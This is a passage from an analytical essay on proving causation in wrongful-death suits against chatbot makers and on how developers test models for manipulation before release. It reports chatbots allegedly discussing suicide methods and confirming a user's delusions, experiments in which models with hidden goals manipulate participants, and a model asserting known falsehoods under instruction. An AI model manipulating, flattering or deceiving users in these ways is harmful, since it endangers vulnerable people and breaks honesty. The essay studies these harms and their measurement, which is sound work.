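| Failure to warn | The same assistant with an adequate warning | Would she have read the warning and acted on it? |

None of these starts by comparing the chats with no chats at all, which is what most relatives have in mind. The difference can decide the case. Suppose that 50 in every 100 workers like Petra resign after talking to the actual assistant, 35 would resign after talking to a safer one, and 20 would resign with no assistant. Suppose also that neither version ever keeps anyone in a job, and that the actual one never keeps anyone who would leave after talking to the safer one. The probability that the assistant made the difference is then

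(50 − 20) / 50 = 60 per cent compared with no assistant, and

(50 − 35) / 50 = 30 per cent compared with the safer one.

Petra would meet the civil standard if the court compared using the chatbot with not using one, but not if it compared the chatbot with a differently designed version. A plaintiff who relies on studies of people with and without chatbots may therefore be proving the wrong thing. Trials that assign people to two versions of a model are closer to what a design claim needs.

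In California a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Ayanian notes that the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* relies on consumer expectations. The family therefore does not have to prove that a better design existed, but it is hard to argue that a defect changed the outcome without some idea of how the chatbot would have replied if it had met those expectations.

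A claim that a company failed to warn of a risk depends on whether anyone would have heeded a better warning. In *Motus v. Pfizer*, a widow argued that the maker of the antidepressant Zoloft should have warned doctors more clearly about the risk of suicide. Her husband's doctor had not read the manufacturer's information before prescribing the drug, so a clearer warning would not have changed the decision to prescribe it. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claim in 2004.

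The warning claim can also make the comparison with no chatbot relevant again. A parent may say that with a proper warning they would have kept their child off the app. The court would then have to consider how the child would have fared without the app.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. TechSpot reports that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon started discussing suicidal thoughts with it. The complaint alleges that the chatbot presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, discussed suicide methods with him and helped him plan his death. The complaint calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

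In that phrase, "result" is a claim of cause in fact, and "predictable" is a reply to the objection that suicide is an unforeseeable intervening act. To show that the suicide was predictable, the complaint cites figures from OpenAI's own monitoring system, which allegedly flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had a system that detected the danger to Adam in particular, whereas the railway in *Scheffer* had no way to detect such a danger.

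The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would include any reply that urged him to call a crisis line. A court needs to know how many of the mentions encouraged him, how many discouraged him, and where each came in the conversation.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that the full chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Its main reasons were that Adam had told the chatbot he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Carrier Management (2025) adds that these messages pointed him towards crisis resources and people he trusted.

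The first reason is confounding. Distress that began before the chats could explain both why he confided in a chatbot and why he died. But a high risk from other causes doesn't by itself make the chats less likely to have mattered. To use invented numbers, suppose that over some period the chatbot raises the suicide rate from 1 to 3 in 100,000 among users with no history of distress, and from 1 to 3 in 1,000 among users with one. In both groups, at least two of every three deaths among chatbot users would not have happened in that period without the chatbot. The history weakens the family's case only if the chatbot raises risk by a smaller proportion in people who are already vulnerable.

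A person's history of vulnerability could also strengthen the argument for causation, because vulnerable people may be the most susceptible to what a chatbot writes. Under a related rule in tort law, defendants must take their victims as they find them, so a person's fragility is not in itself a defence.

If Adam ignored 100 directions to seek help, he might also have ignored a safer chatbot that gave more of them. This is a serious objection to any claim that better referrals would have saved him. It is a weaker objection to claims about other changes, such as ending the conversation, refusing certain requests or alerting a parent, because the log does not show how he would have reacted to those. The number of referrals also does not show the chatbot's overall effect, since the complaint alleges that other replies in the same months worked against them.

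OpenAI also argues that Adam's own misuse of the product caused the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part" (quoted in TechSpot). The words "or in part" allow the defence to succeed partly as well as fully. If misuse was the whole cause, OpenAI owes nothing, but if it was only part of the cause, ChatGPT may have been another part, and a court could reduce the damages in proportion to each side's fault. Misuse that the company should have expected generally doesn't break the chain of causation, and it isn't hard to foresee that teenagers will confide in a chatbot.

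Each side, in effect, accuses the other of quoting selectively from the chat log. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used portions of the chats that need more context, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. A full transcript would settle much more of the dispute over what the chats meant than of the dispute over whether they caused the harm.

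### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises her account. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and allegedly became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged messages with his favourite character and died by suicide moments afterwards.

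The sequence suggests an influence, but like any before-and-after comparison of one person, it can't rule out other causes. A boy who was becoming depressed for other reasons might have turned to the app and left the team at about the same time. Clinical records would normally be good evidence of such causes. Sewell's therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and thought social media was responsible, but didn't know about the app and so couldn't assess its effect. The final exchange, as the order quotes it, never refers openly to death, so a trial would also have had to consider how Sewell understood it.

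In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, but she did not resolve any of this. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and considers whether they would make the defendants liable.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida discussed causation only briefly. Garcia alleged that the characters' humanlike manner was a defect, and that it led Sewell to read too much meaning into text for which nobody was accountable. The court held that this was enough to allege that the defect caused his death. For the claim against Google, which allegedly contributed technology to the app, Garcia also had to allege that integrating Google's model made the app defective.

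On the failure-to-warn claim, the judge relied on Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. This kind of warning claim compares what happened with what would have happened if he had not used the chatbot. At trial, Garcia would have had to support her statement with evidence, and her decision to confiscate his phone might have helped.

The judge treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions within it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this line illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. The objection also applies to causation, because in a conversation with a fictional queen, the character's manner is a large part of the content. To isolate the defect,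 a jury would have to imagine the same ideas from a character with a less human manner and ask whether Sewell would have lived.

Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it along with several others. A court filing quoted in Rinkerman (2026), *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, shows that the parties in a related Colorado case, *Montoya*, had reached an agreement in principle by 6 January. A settlement doesn't establish causation, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial.

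### One conversation and two deaths

*Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours. His estate alleges that the chatbot confirmed his delusion that his mother and others were conspiring against him. The complaint asserts, in the language of the but-for test, that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

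The estate of Soelberg's mother, Adams, had already sued in a California state court. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case over Soelberg's suicide because the two cases overlapped. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused. He wrote that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged them in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide.

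This ruling decided which court should hear the dispute, so it doesn't find that ChatGPT caused either death. But the causal point is right. Suppose the chatbot convinced Soelberg that his mother was dangerous, he killed her, and he then killed himself out of horror at what he had done. The chatbot would have caused his suicide by leading him to kill her. If he had instead been suicidal for years and likely to die that summer anyway, the chatbot could be a cause of his mother's death but not of his.

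The two deaths also differ in foreseeability. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risk the company knew about. Evidence that OpenAI knew some users were suicidal would not prove it knew some might attack their relatives. The old rule about suicide also affects only the claim over the son's death. Adams made no choice that could break the chain of causation, though OpenAI can argue that her son's violence did.

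### The coordinated cases

California has gathered many of the lawsuits into one proceeding. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate and listed twelve cases, including *Raine* and the one brought by Adams's estate. OpenAI supported the petition, and the plaintiffs in those two cases opposed it.

By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April, alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted and romanticised death. The chat log should show whether the chatbot raised these themes first.

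Coordinating the cases helps much more with general causation than with specific causation. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the cases share a defendant, a product and even a version of it. Experts could therefore address a single time whether memory, flattery and a humanlike manner can contribute to psychosis or suicide. But the answer wouldn't show what would have happened to each person without the chatbot, because they differ in age, history and what they discussed. A strong general finding could still make OpenAI more likely to settle cases in which specific causation is doubtful.

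A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take the cases outside product liability law. The families would then have to rely more on negligence, and courts would compare OpenAI with a more careful company instead of comparing ChatGPT with a safer chatbot. Both comparisons may lead to the same result if a careful company would have built the safer chatbot.

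State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight lawsuits they filed on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. States can often win penalties for deceptive claims without proving that the deception caused a particular person's death, so these cases may avoid the hardest causal question. A victory for the states would therefore do little to prove causation in *Raine*.

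### How jurors judge causes

If one of the private cases reaches a jury, ordinary people will apply these tests, and psychologists have found that blame affects how people judge causes.

In *Culpable Causation* (1992), the psychologist Mark Alicke told people about a driver who speeds home and has an accident. In one version he is hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in another to hide cocaine. People more often named him as the main cause of the accident when he was hiding cocaine, even though the driving was the same.

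Breaking a rule has a similar effect. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) described a receptionist who runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one, though only the assistant was allowed to. People mostly agreed that the professor had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had, although the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one. David Lagnado and Shelley Channon (2008) found that people also give more causal weight to deliberate acts than to accidental ones, and more to acts whose results the person could foresee.

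These experiments did not involve chatbots, and jurors hear days of evidence and a judge's instructions instead of a short story. Still, the results suggest how each side might influence a finding of cause in fact without new evidence about what would have happened without the chatbot. Proof that a company ignored its own safety warnings could make its chatbot seem more of a cause. Proof that a user broke the terms of service could make the user seem more of a cause, so OpenAI's argument about misuse could help the company beyond its legal effect. And because suicide is usually a deliberate act, some jurors may attribute the death only to the person who died, much as the Supreme Court did in 1881.

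## Tests of manipulation before a model is released

A court hearing a negligence claim may have to decide whether proper testing would have caught a chatbot's harmful replies. Developers and researchers test for manipulation by sending a model fixed prompts, having it talk to simulated users, or running experiments with people. Fixed prompts and simulated users can measure a model's tendency to produce manipulative cues, but only experiments with people can measure how effectively it changes beliefs or actions.

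### Prompts, simulated users and people

In a test with fixed prompts, the tester sends the model a prepared list of messages, and a second language model scores each reply. One message might ask whether to resign because of a manager who never listens. The second model then checks whether the reply plays on the user's fears or invents a deadline. DarkBench, which Akbulut and colleagues cite as an example, covers flattery and tactics for keeping users engaged. Testers can easily repeat such a test on every new version of a model, but a test that stops after one reply would miss a chatbot that applies pressure only when the user hesitates.

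Related tests check whether a model will try to persuade people of harmful things on request. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on topics such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. These results measure willingness to persuade, and a model that usually refuses could still be very persuasive when it does argue.

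In tests with simulated users, a language model plays the person, so the conversation can run for many turns. Testers can vary the user's knowledge or stubbornness and generate thousands of conversations, including ones too harmful to try on real people. But no real person's beliefs change in these conversations. Experiments with people measure that change, but they cost much more, and testers have to keep the stakes low for ethical reasons.

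### Google DeepMind's experiment

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three countries (Britain, the United States and India) and three domains (public policy, finance and health).

Participants in the policy studies considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had more, or less certain, side effects. Everyone rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated it again.

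People were randomly assigned to one of three ways of learning more. One group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as turning them against the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. A second group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those cues, and that was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Both groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the chatbot. A control group turned over a set of cards that favoured one side.

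The researchers counted a belief as "strengthened" if a person began neutral or on the side being promoted and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as "flipped" if the person began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

Participants could also act by signing a petition and donating part of a bonus, by asking to see a financial adviser and investing a bonus in their chosen strategy, or by asking to see a health adviser and giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were fictional.

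The table gives odds ratios for the chat compared with the cards, with 95 per cent intervals. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common after the chat.

| Domain and outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Policy: signed petition | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) |
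| Policy: donated | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) |
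| Health: belief flipped | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) |
| Health: paid for trial | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) |

Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than percentages do. The ratio of 4.76 corresponds to 49 per cent of people strengthening their belief after the manipulative chat, compared with 17 per cent after the cards. The ratio of 1.52 corresponds to 62 per cent investing their bonus, compared with 52 per cent.

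The chats generally affected actions less than beliefs, and the petition result partly reflects changes in belief. The researchers offered each participant a petition that matched their final opinion, but counted only signatures on the side the chatbot was promoting. The chatbot could therefore raise the count by changing people's minds, without making anyone more willing to act on their opinion. Signing rose from 34 per cent with the cards to 40 per cent with the manipulative chatbot. If nobody who began on the promoted side left it, changes of opinion would account for roughly 60 per cent of that rise.

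### The cards affect the result

All these odds ratios depend on how persuasive the cards were. In health, 50 per cent of people strengthened their belief after talking to the chatbot with only a hidden goal, compared with 58 per cent after reading the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards or the search results on the policy cards. The lower figure for the chatbot therefore doesn't show that it made people more resistant.

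The cards explain much of the apparent difference between domains, as the share of people who strengthened their belief shows.

| Domain | After the cards | After the manipulative chat |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 59% |

Judged by odds ratios, the chatbot was by far the most effective in finance and had almost no effect in health. Yet a slightly larger share of people strengthened their belief after the health chat than after the finance chat. These shares don't measure the chatbot's effect either, because the number of people who would have changed their ratings anyway may differ between tasks.

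The chatbot may also have been worse at discussing health. On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot that had only a hidden goal at 2.8 for its knowledge of health and 4.3 for its knowledge of public policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

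The comparison with the cards estimates how much more a one-sided chat influences people than one-sided reading does, which helps in judging whether a propagandist would gain from switching to a chatbot. It does not isolate the effect of manipulation, because an honest chatbot arguing for the same side might have outperformed the cards by just as much. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, chatbots changed many people's minds mainly with facts.

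To isolate manipulation, researchers would need to compare it with honest persuasion. Two groups would talk to the same model, which would argue for the same position with the same facts in replies of the same length. The model would also use guilt, fear or false urgency with only one of the groups. In Petra's case, both versions of the assistant would urge her to leave and work out how long her savings would last, but only one would keep bringing up her dread of turning forty.

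To better isolate the effect of manipulation, researchers could have the model include one manipulative sentence in each reply. For a random half of the participants, a program would replace that sentence with a neutral one before sending the reply. Comparing both groups with a third that had no persuasive conversation would show how much each version influenced people overall.

### More cues, similar results

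Akbulut and colleagues come closest to this when they compare two chatbots, one instructed to use manipulative cues and one given only a hidden goal. In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the first chatbot's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second's, but the two had similar effects. Among people who began on the side opposite the chatbot's, 49 per cent changed sides after talking to the first and 46 per cent after talking to the second. Petition signing rates were 40 and 39 per cent, and about 15 per cent of each group donated.

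None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study can't show that the extra cues had no effect. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in the share of people who changed sides runs from about −3 to 9 percentage points. If manipulative cues convinced an extra 5 people in every 100, this study could easily have missed it.

The chatbot with only a hidden goal is also an imperfect example of honest persuasion. It concealed its aim, which some philosophers would already call manipulative, and it still used some cues. Unlike the other chatbot, it had instructions against misinformation and deception, so a gap between the two might not come from the cues.

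The two chatbots' effects did differ outside public policy. In health, 55 per cent of people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position changed their preference after the manipulative chat, compared with 41 per cent after the non-manipulative chat. The manipulative chatbot also strengthened beliefs more often in both health and finance. These results are evidence against the idea that manipulative instructions make little difference. But the researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, the only domain where they had checked the judge's accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether the cues explain the gap in health or whether the instructions simply made the chatbot livelier. People also rated the manipulative chatbot as more knowledgeable.

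The researchers also tested whether individual cues were correlated with outcomes. People changed their beliefs more when the chatbot maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources around the participant, such as the news media. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. The chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so this does not show that guilt backfires. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some could be due to chance.

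### What counts as a manipulative cue?

The judge, a language model, looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group, casting doubt on people's surroundings, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The list does not include flattery, so an assistant that told Petra every evening that she deserved much better could score zero. Yet in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a flattering model made people less willing to apologise than a critical one did.

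On clear examples labelled by experts, the judge was right 95 per cent of the time. On harder examples, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of these harder cases agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance, and they agreed with the ordinary raters even less. These errors are probably too small to explain the gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent, but they could easily produce a difference of two or three points between models.

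In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judgements can predict how much people change their minds. They asked 1,035 British and American adults to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as promoting risky investments) or beneficial. In others it had none. Before and after the chat, people rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100.

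The researchers then had GPT-4o score the conversations, using prompts from four earlier projects on manipulation and persuasion. They compared nine scores with how much each person's belief changed. Eight, including ratings of truthfulness and tests for manipulative tactics, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak correlation of 0.14.

Developers can't use a low score for manipulative language as evidence that a model has little influence. A person may ignore an obvious attempt at manipulation, or change their mind because of a good argument. Shen and colleagues stress that a detector can still be good at finding manipulative language. If manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, as El-Sayed and colleagues hold, developers have a reason to reduce such language whatever its effect.

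### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Outcomes in Britain and the United States differed from each other in 5 of 12. In health and public policy, Indian participants more often took the actions offered but less often strengthened their beliefs.

The researchers conclude that a test in one country may not apply to another. This seems likely, but their comparisons don't show that AI influenced Indians differently, because each country's total includes people who only read the cards. If Indian participants were generally readier to sign a petition or give up a bonus, the totals would differ even if the chatbot had the same effect everywhere. To show that the effect differed, the researchers would need to estimate the difference between chat and cards in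 each country and then compare those estimates. The policies, funds and sums of money also varied between countries.

### Can a language model stand in for a person?

If a language model could predict how people respond, developers could measure efficacy without recruiting participants. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving four models each conversation's transcript and the person's first rating, and asking them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and GPT-4o was the most accurate. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores made little difference for most models.

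The sizes of the errors are less promising than these correlations. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, while predicting no change for everyone would have been off by about 16, the average change in people's ratings. The other three models, without personal details, were off by between 15.6 and 16.6 points, about the same as predicting no change. Some of the correlation may also come from the first rating rather than the conversation. A person who starts at 95 has little room to move up, so a model can often guess the direction of any change without reading the conversation.

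Averaging across many people would remove only some of the error, because the models also tended to be wrong in one direction. GPT-4o underestimated the average change by 1.3 points, and Llama 3.1 overestimated it by 2.8 points. For comparison, the entire effect in the American voter experiment was only 2 to 3 points. A consistent bias would cancel out when a developer compares two versions of a chatbot, but Llama's predictions were worse when the chatbot had a harmful aim, which is the case the developer most wants to measure. All four models are much older than today's best, and newer ones may do better.

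A simulated user has a harder task than these models, which read what a real person had written, because it also has to invent the person's side of the conversation.

Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues used them in place of people, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent when the model had manipulative instructions, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. They think real and simulated participants converse differently. They could also give the model more hostile instructions because no person would read its replies, and this may explain some of the increase.

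The simulations included a condition that the experiment with people lacked, in which the model simply helped the user reach a decision. Only 1.9 per cent of its replies contained a cue. This condition most resembles Petra's assistant, and the result suggests that most of the cues came from giving the model a side to promote. The result doesn't show that ordinary assistants have little influence, because the count leaves out flattery and doesn't measure effects.

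### Simulations based on real cases

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to study harms too serious to risk causing in an experiment. They collected 18 reported cases of people who came to severe harm after using chatbots, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide.

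GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done in each of 18 cases and what had happened to the person. For each case, it then wrote five new scenarios for each of 24 kinds of user, who differed in age, gender and income, giving 2,160 scenarios in total. The user's messages in each scenario followed a clinical model of how the condition gets worse. Four language models responded to every scenario, which produced 157,054 exchanges.

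A smaller version of GPT-5 judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. Excluding the opening exchanges that set the scene, 37 per cent of replies were judged to make things worse and 53 per cent to make them better. In some high-risk situations, certain models made things worse more than 70 per cent of the time.

In these figures, "worse" is the judge's prediction, not an observed effect on a person. The simulated user's decline followed a planned course, so the simulations can't show whether better replies would have prevented it. The judge read each reply without the earlier conversation, which kept its ratings independent. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used long conversations because harm can build up gradually, and a judge that reads one reply at a time may miss that buildup.

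The researchers describe the cases they chose as ones where chatbots demonstrably contributed to the harm, but reports of this kind rarely establish what would have happened without the chatbot. The simulations can't establish this either, because they start from the reported pattern. They are more useful for finding bad replies. A developer who sees a model endorse a delusion in a simulation has good reason to fix the model without waiting for proof that such replies cause psychosis.

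The models gave worse replies to elderly users and better ones to users with low or middle incomes than to those with high incomes. A simulation should detect such differences well, because a tester can change the user's age and keep everything else the same. But in this study GPT-5 wrote different stories for each group, which could explain part of the differences.

### What Google reports

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines capability levels at which a model could create a risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to add harm on a severe scale to what would be expected in a world without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

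The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses a persuasive model to do harm. This definition does not clearly cover an assistant whose ordinary agreeableness harms some users without anyone intending it. The April version also introduced lower levels for some risks, to cover harm that is significant but not severe, but manipulation does not yet have one.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the tests behind one release decision. Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to manipulate and when just helping a simulated user decide. In an experiment with 610 people in Britain, both models outperformed the cards on most measures but did not differ significantly from each other. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the threshold. It based this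 conclusion mainly on efficacy, because the threshold concerns what a model can do when someone misuses it.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the newer model was no more manipulative. Of the 610 participants, 421 talked to a chatbot, and even an experiment with 421 people for each model would reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more in an outcome that half of them show. The actions were donations and petitions, and the participants were all in Britain. The later study by Akbulut and colleagues found much larger effects in finance, at least compared with the cards, so the report may have missed the domain where the model was most effective.

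The report gives no figure for the threshold, so readers can't check how far below it the results were. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay about system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with new models), argues that readers should be able to trace each step from the task to the final judgement of risk. The essay's main example comes from OpenAI, but this report's missing threshold leaves the same kind of gap.

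### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

*Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes Anthropic's main test of manipulation, in which a model tries to run a propaganda campaign on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents. One scenario involves discouraging people from voting. Anthropic gives the task to a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards, to measure what the model can do rather than what it would agree to do.

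Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The test appears saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models. The targets were also simulated, so a high score doesn't show that the campaign would influence real people. Anthropic describes the test's limits fairly, but whether the model has reached the threshold remains an open question.

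A test of propaganda campaigns also reveals little about private conversations like Petra's. The same document reports a more relevant finding, that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a company's standing instructions told it to assert something it knew was false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. The assistant's false claim about Petra's bonus could come from such an instruction or from an ordinary mistake, and the two would need different tests.

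Other developers also test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes it among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, an early example, had a section on persuasion that included experiments with people and rated the risk from the model's text as medium. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe dangers. It said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Neither includes a measurement of how much the models influence people.

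## Which standards of evidence manipulation evaluations can meet

OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion through its usage policies leaves open what evidence would show that a model doesn't manipulate people. Developers and regulators could ask for any of the five kinds of evidence in the table.

| Evidence | What it shows | Cost | Ethical limits | Available before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
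| Manipulative cues in replies | How often the model attempts the tactics on a list | Low, since software can repeat the test for each version | Few, if the users are simulated | Yes |
| Belief change in a trial | The average effect on stated opinions, relative to the comparison condition | Moderate: hundreds or thousands of paid participants | Researchers must correct any false beliefs afterwards | Yes |
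| Low-stakes action in a trial | The average effect on a small, real choice | Moderate to high | People must be able to afford to regret the choice | Yes |
| Harm in monitored use | Whether serious harm is more common with one version, if users get versions at random | High: up to millions of users, plus records of what happened to them | Consent and privacy | No |
| Proven harm to one person | That the conversation more likely than not made the difference | High for each case: logs, medical records, experts | Somebody has already come to harm | No |

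Spending more on the tests in the first three rows doesn't turn them into evidence of serious harm, because they measure something else.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. If the outcome rate is p0 in one group and p1 in the other, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

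n = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)².

To detect a rise in resignations from 10 to 12 per cent, the developer would need about 3,800 office workers per group, which is expensive but possible.

Suicide is far rarer. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, and a chatbot raises the rate among its users to 11.3, the same 13 per cent rise that follows news of a celebrity's suicide. Then

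n = 7.85 × 0.000213 / 0.000013² ≈ 9.9 million.

The trial would need about ten million people in each group for a year. If the chatbot doubled the rate, the trial would still need about 235,000 per group. The largest persuasion study described earlier had about 77,000 participants.

Recruiting people at high risk would make the trial smaller. If 1 in 100 participants would otherwise die within the year, about 98,000 per group would be enough to detect a 13 per cent rise. But researchers' duty not to expose participants to a possibly harmful chatbot is strongest for these people. The larger trial, with ten million people per group, is no more acceptable, because detecting the effect would still involve about 130 extra deaths.

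A small trial in which nobody is harmed provides little reassurance. When an event does not occur among n people, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no serious harm is therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 people among 100 million users.

No realistic trial before release can test whether a chatbot makes suicide, homicide or a first psychotic episode more common, and a short trial can't test for harm that takes months of conversation to develop. Trials can test effects on milder, more common outcomes, such as small purchases, quarrels or voting intentions, and developers have to decide how much they can infer from those results about the harms they can't test.

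### When a surrogate outcome is valid

Medicine has long used surrogate outcomes, sometimes with disastrous results. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned such patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to a placebo, after confirming that the drugs suppressed their irregular beats. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Echt and colleagues, 1991).

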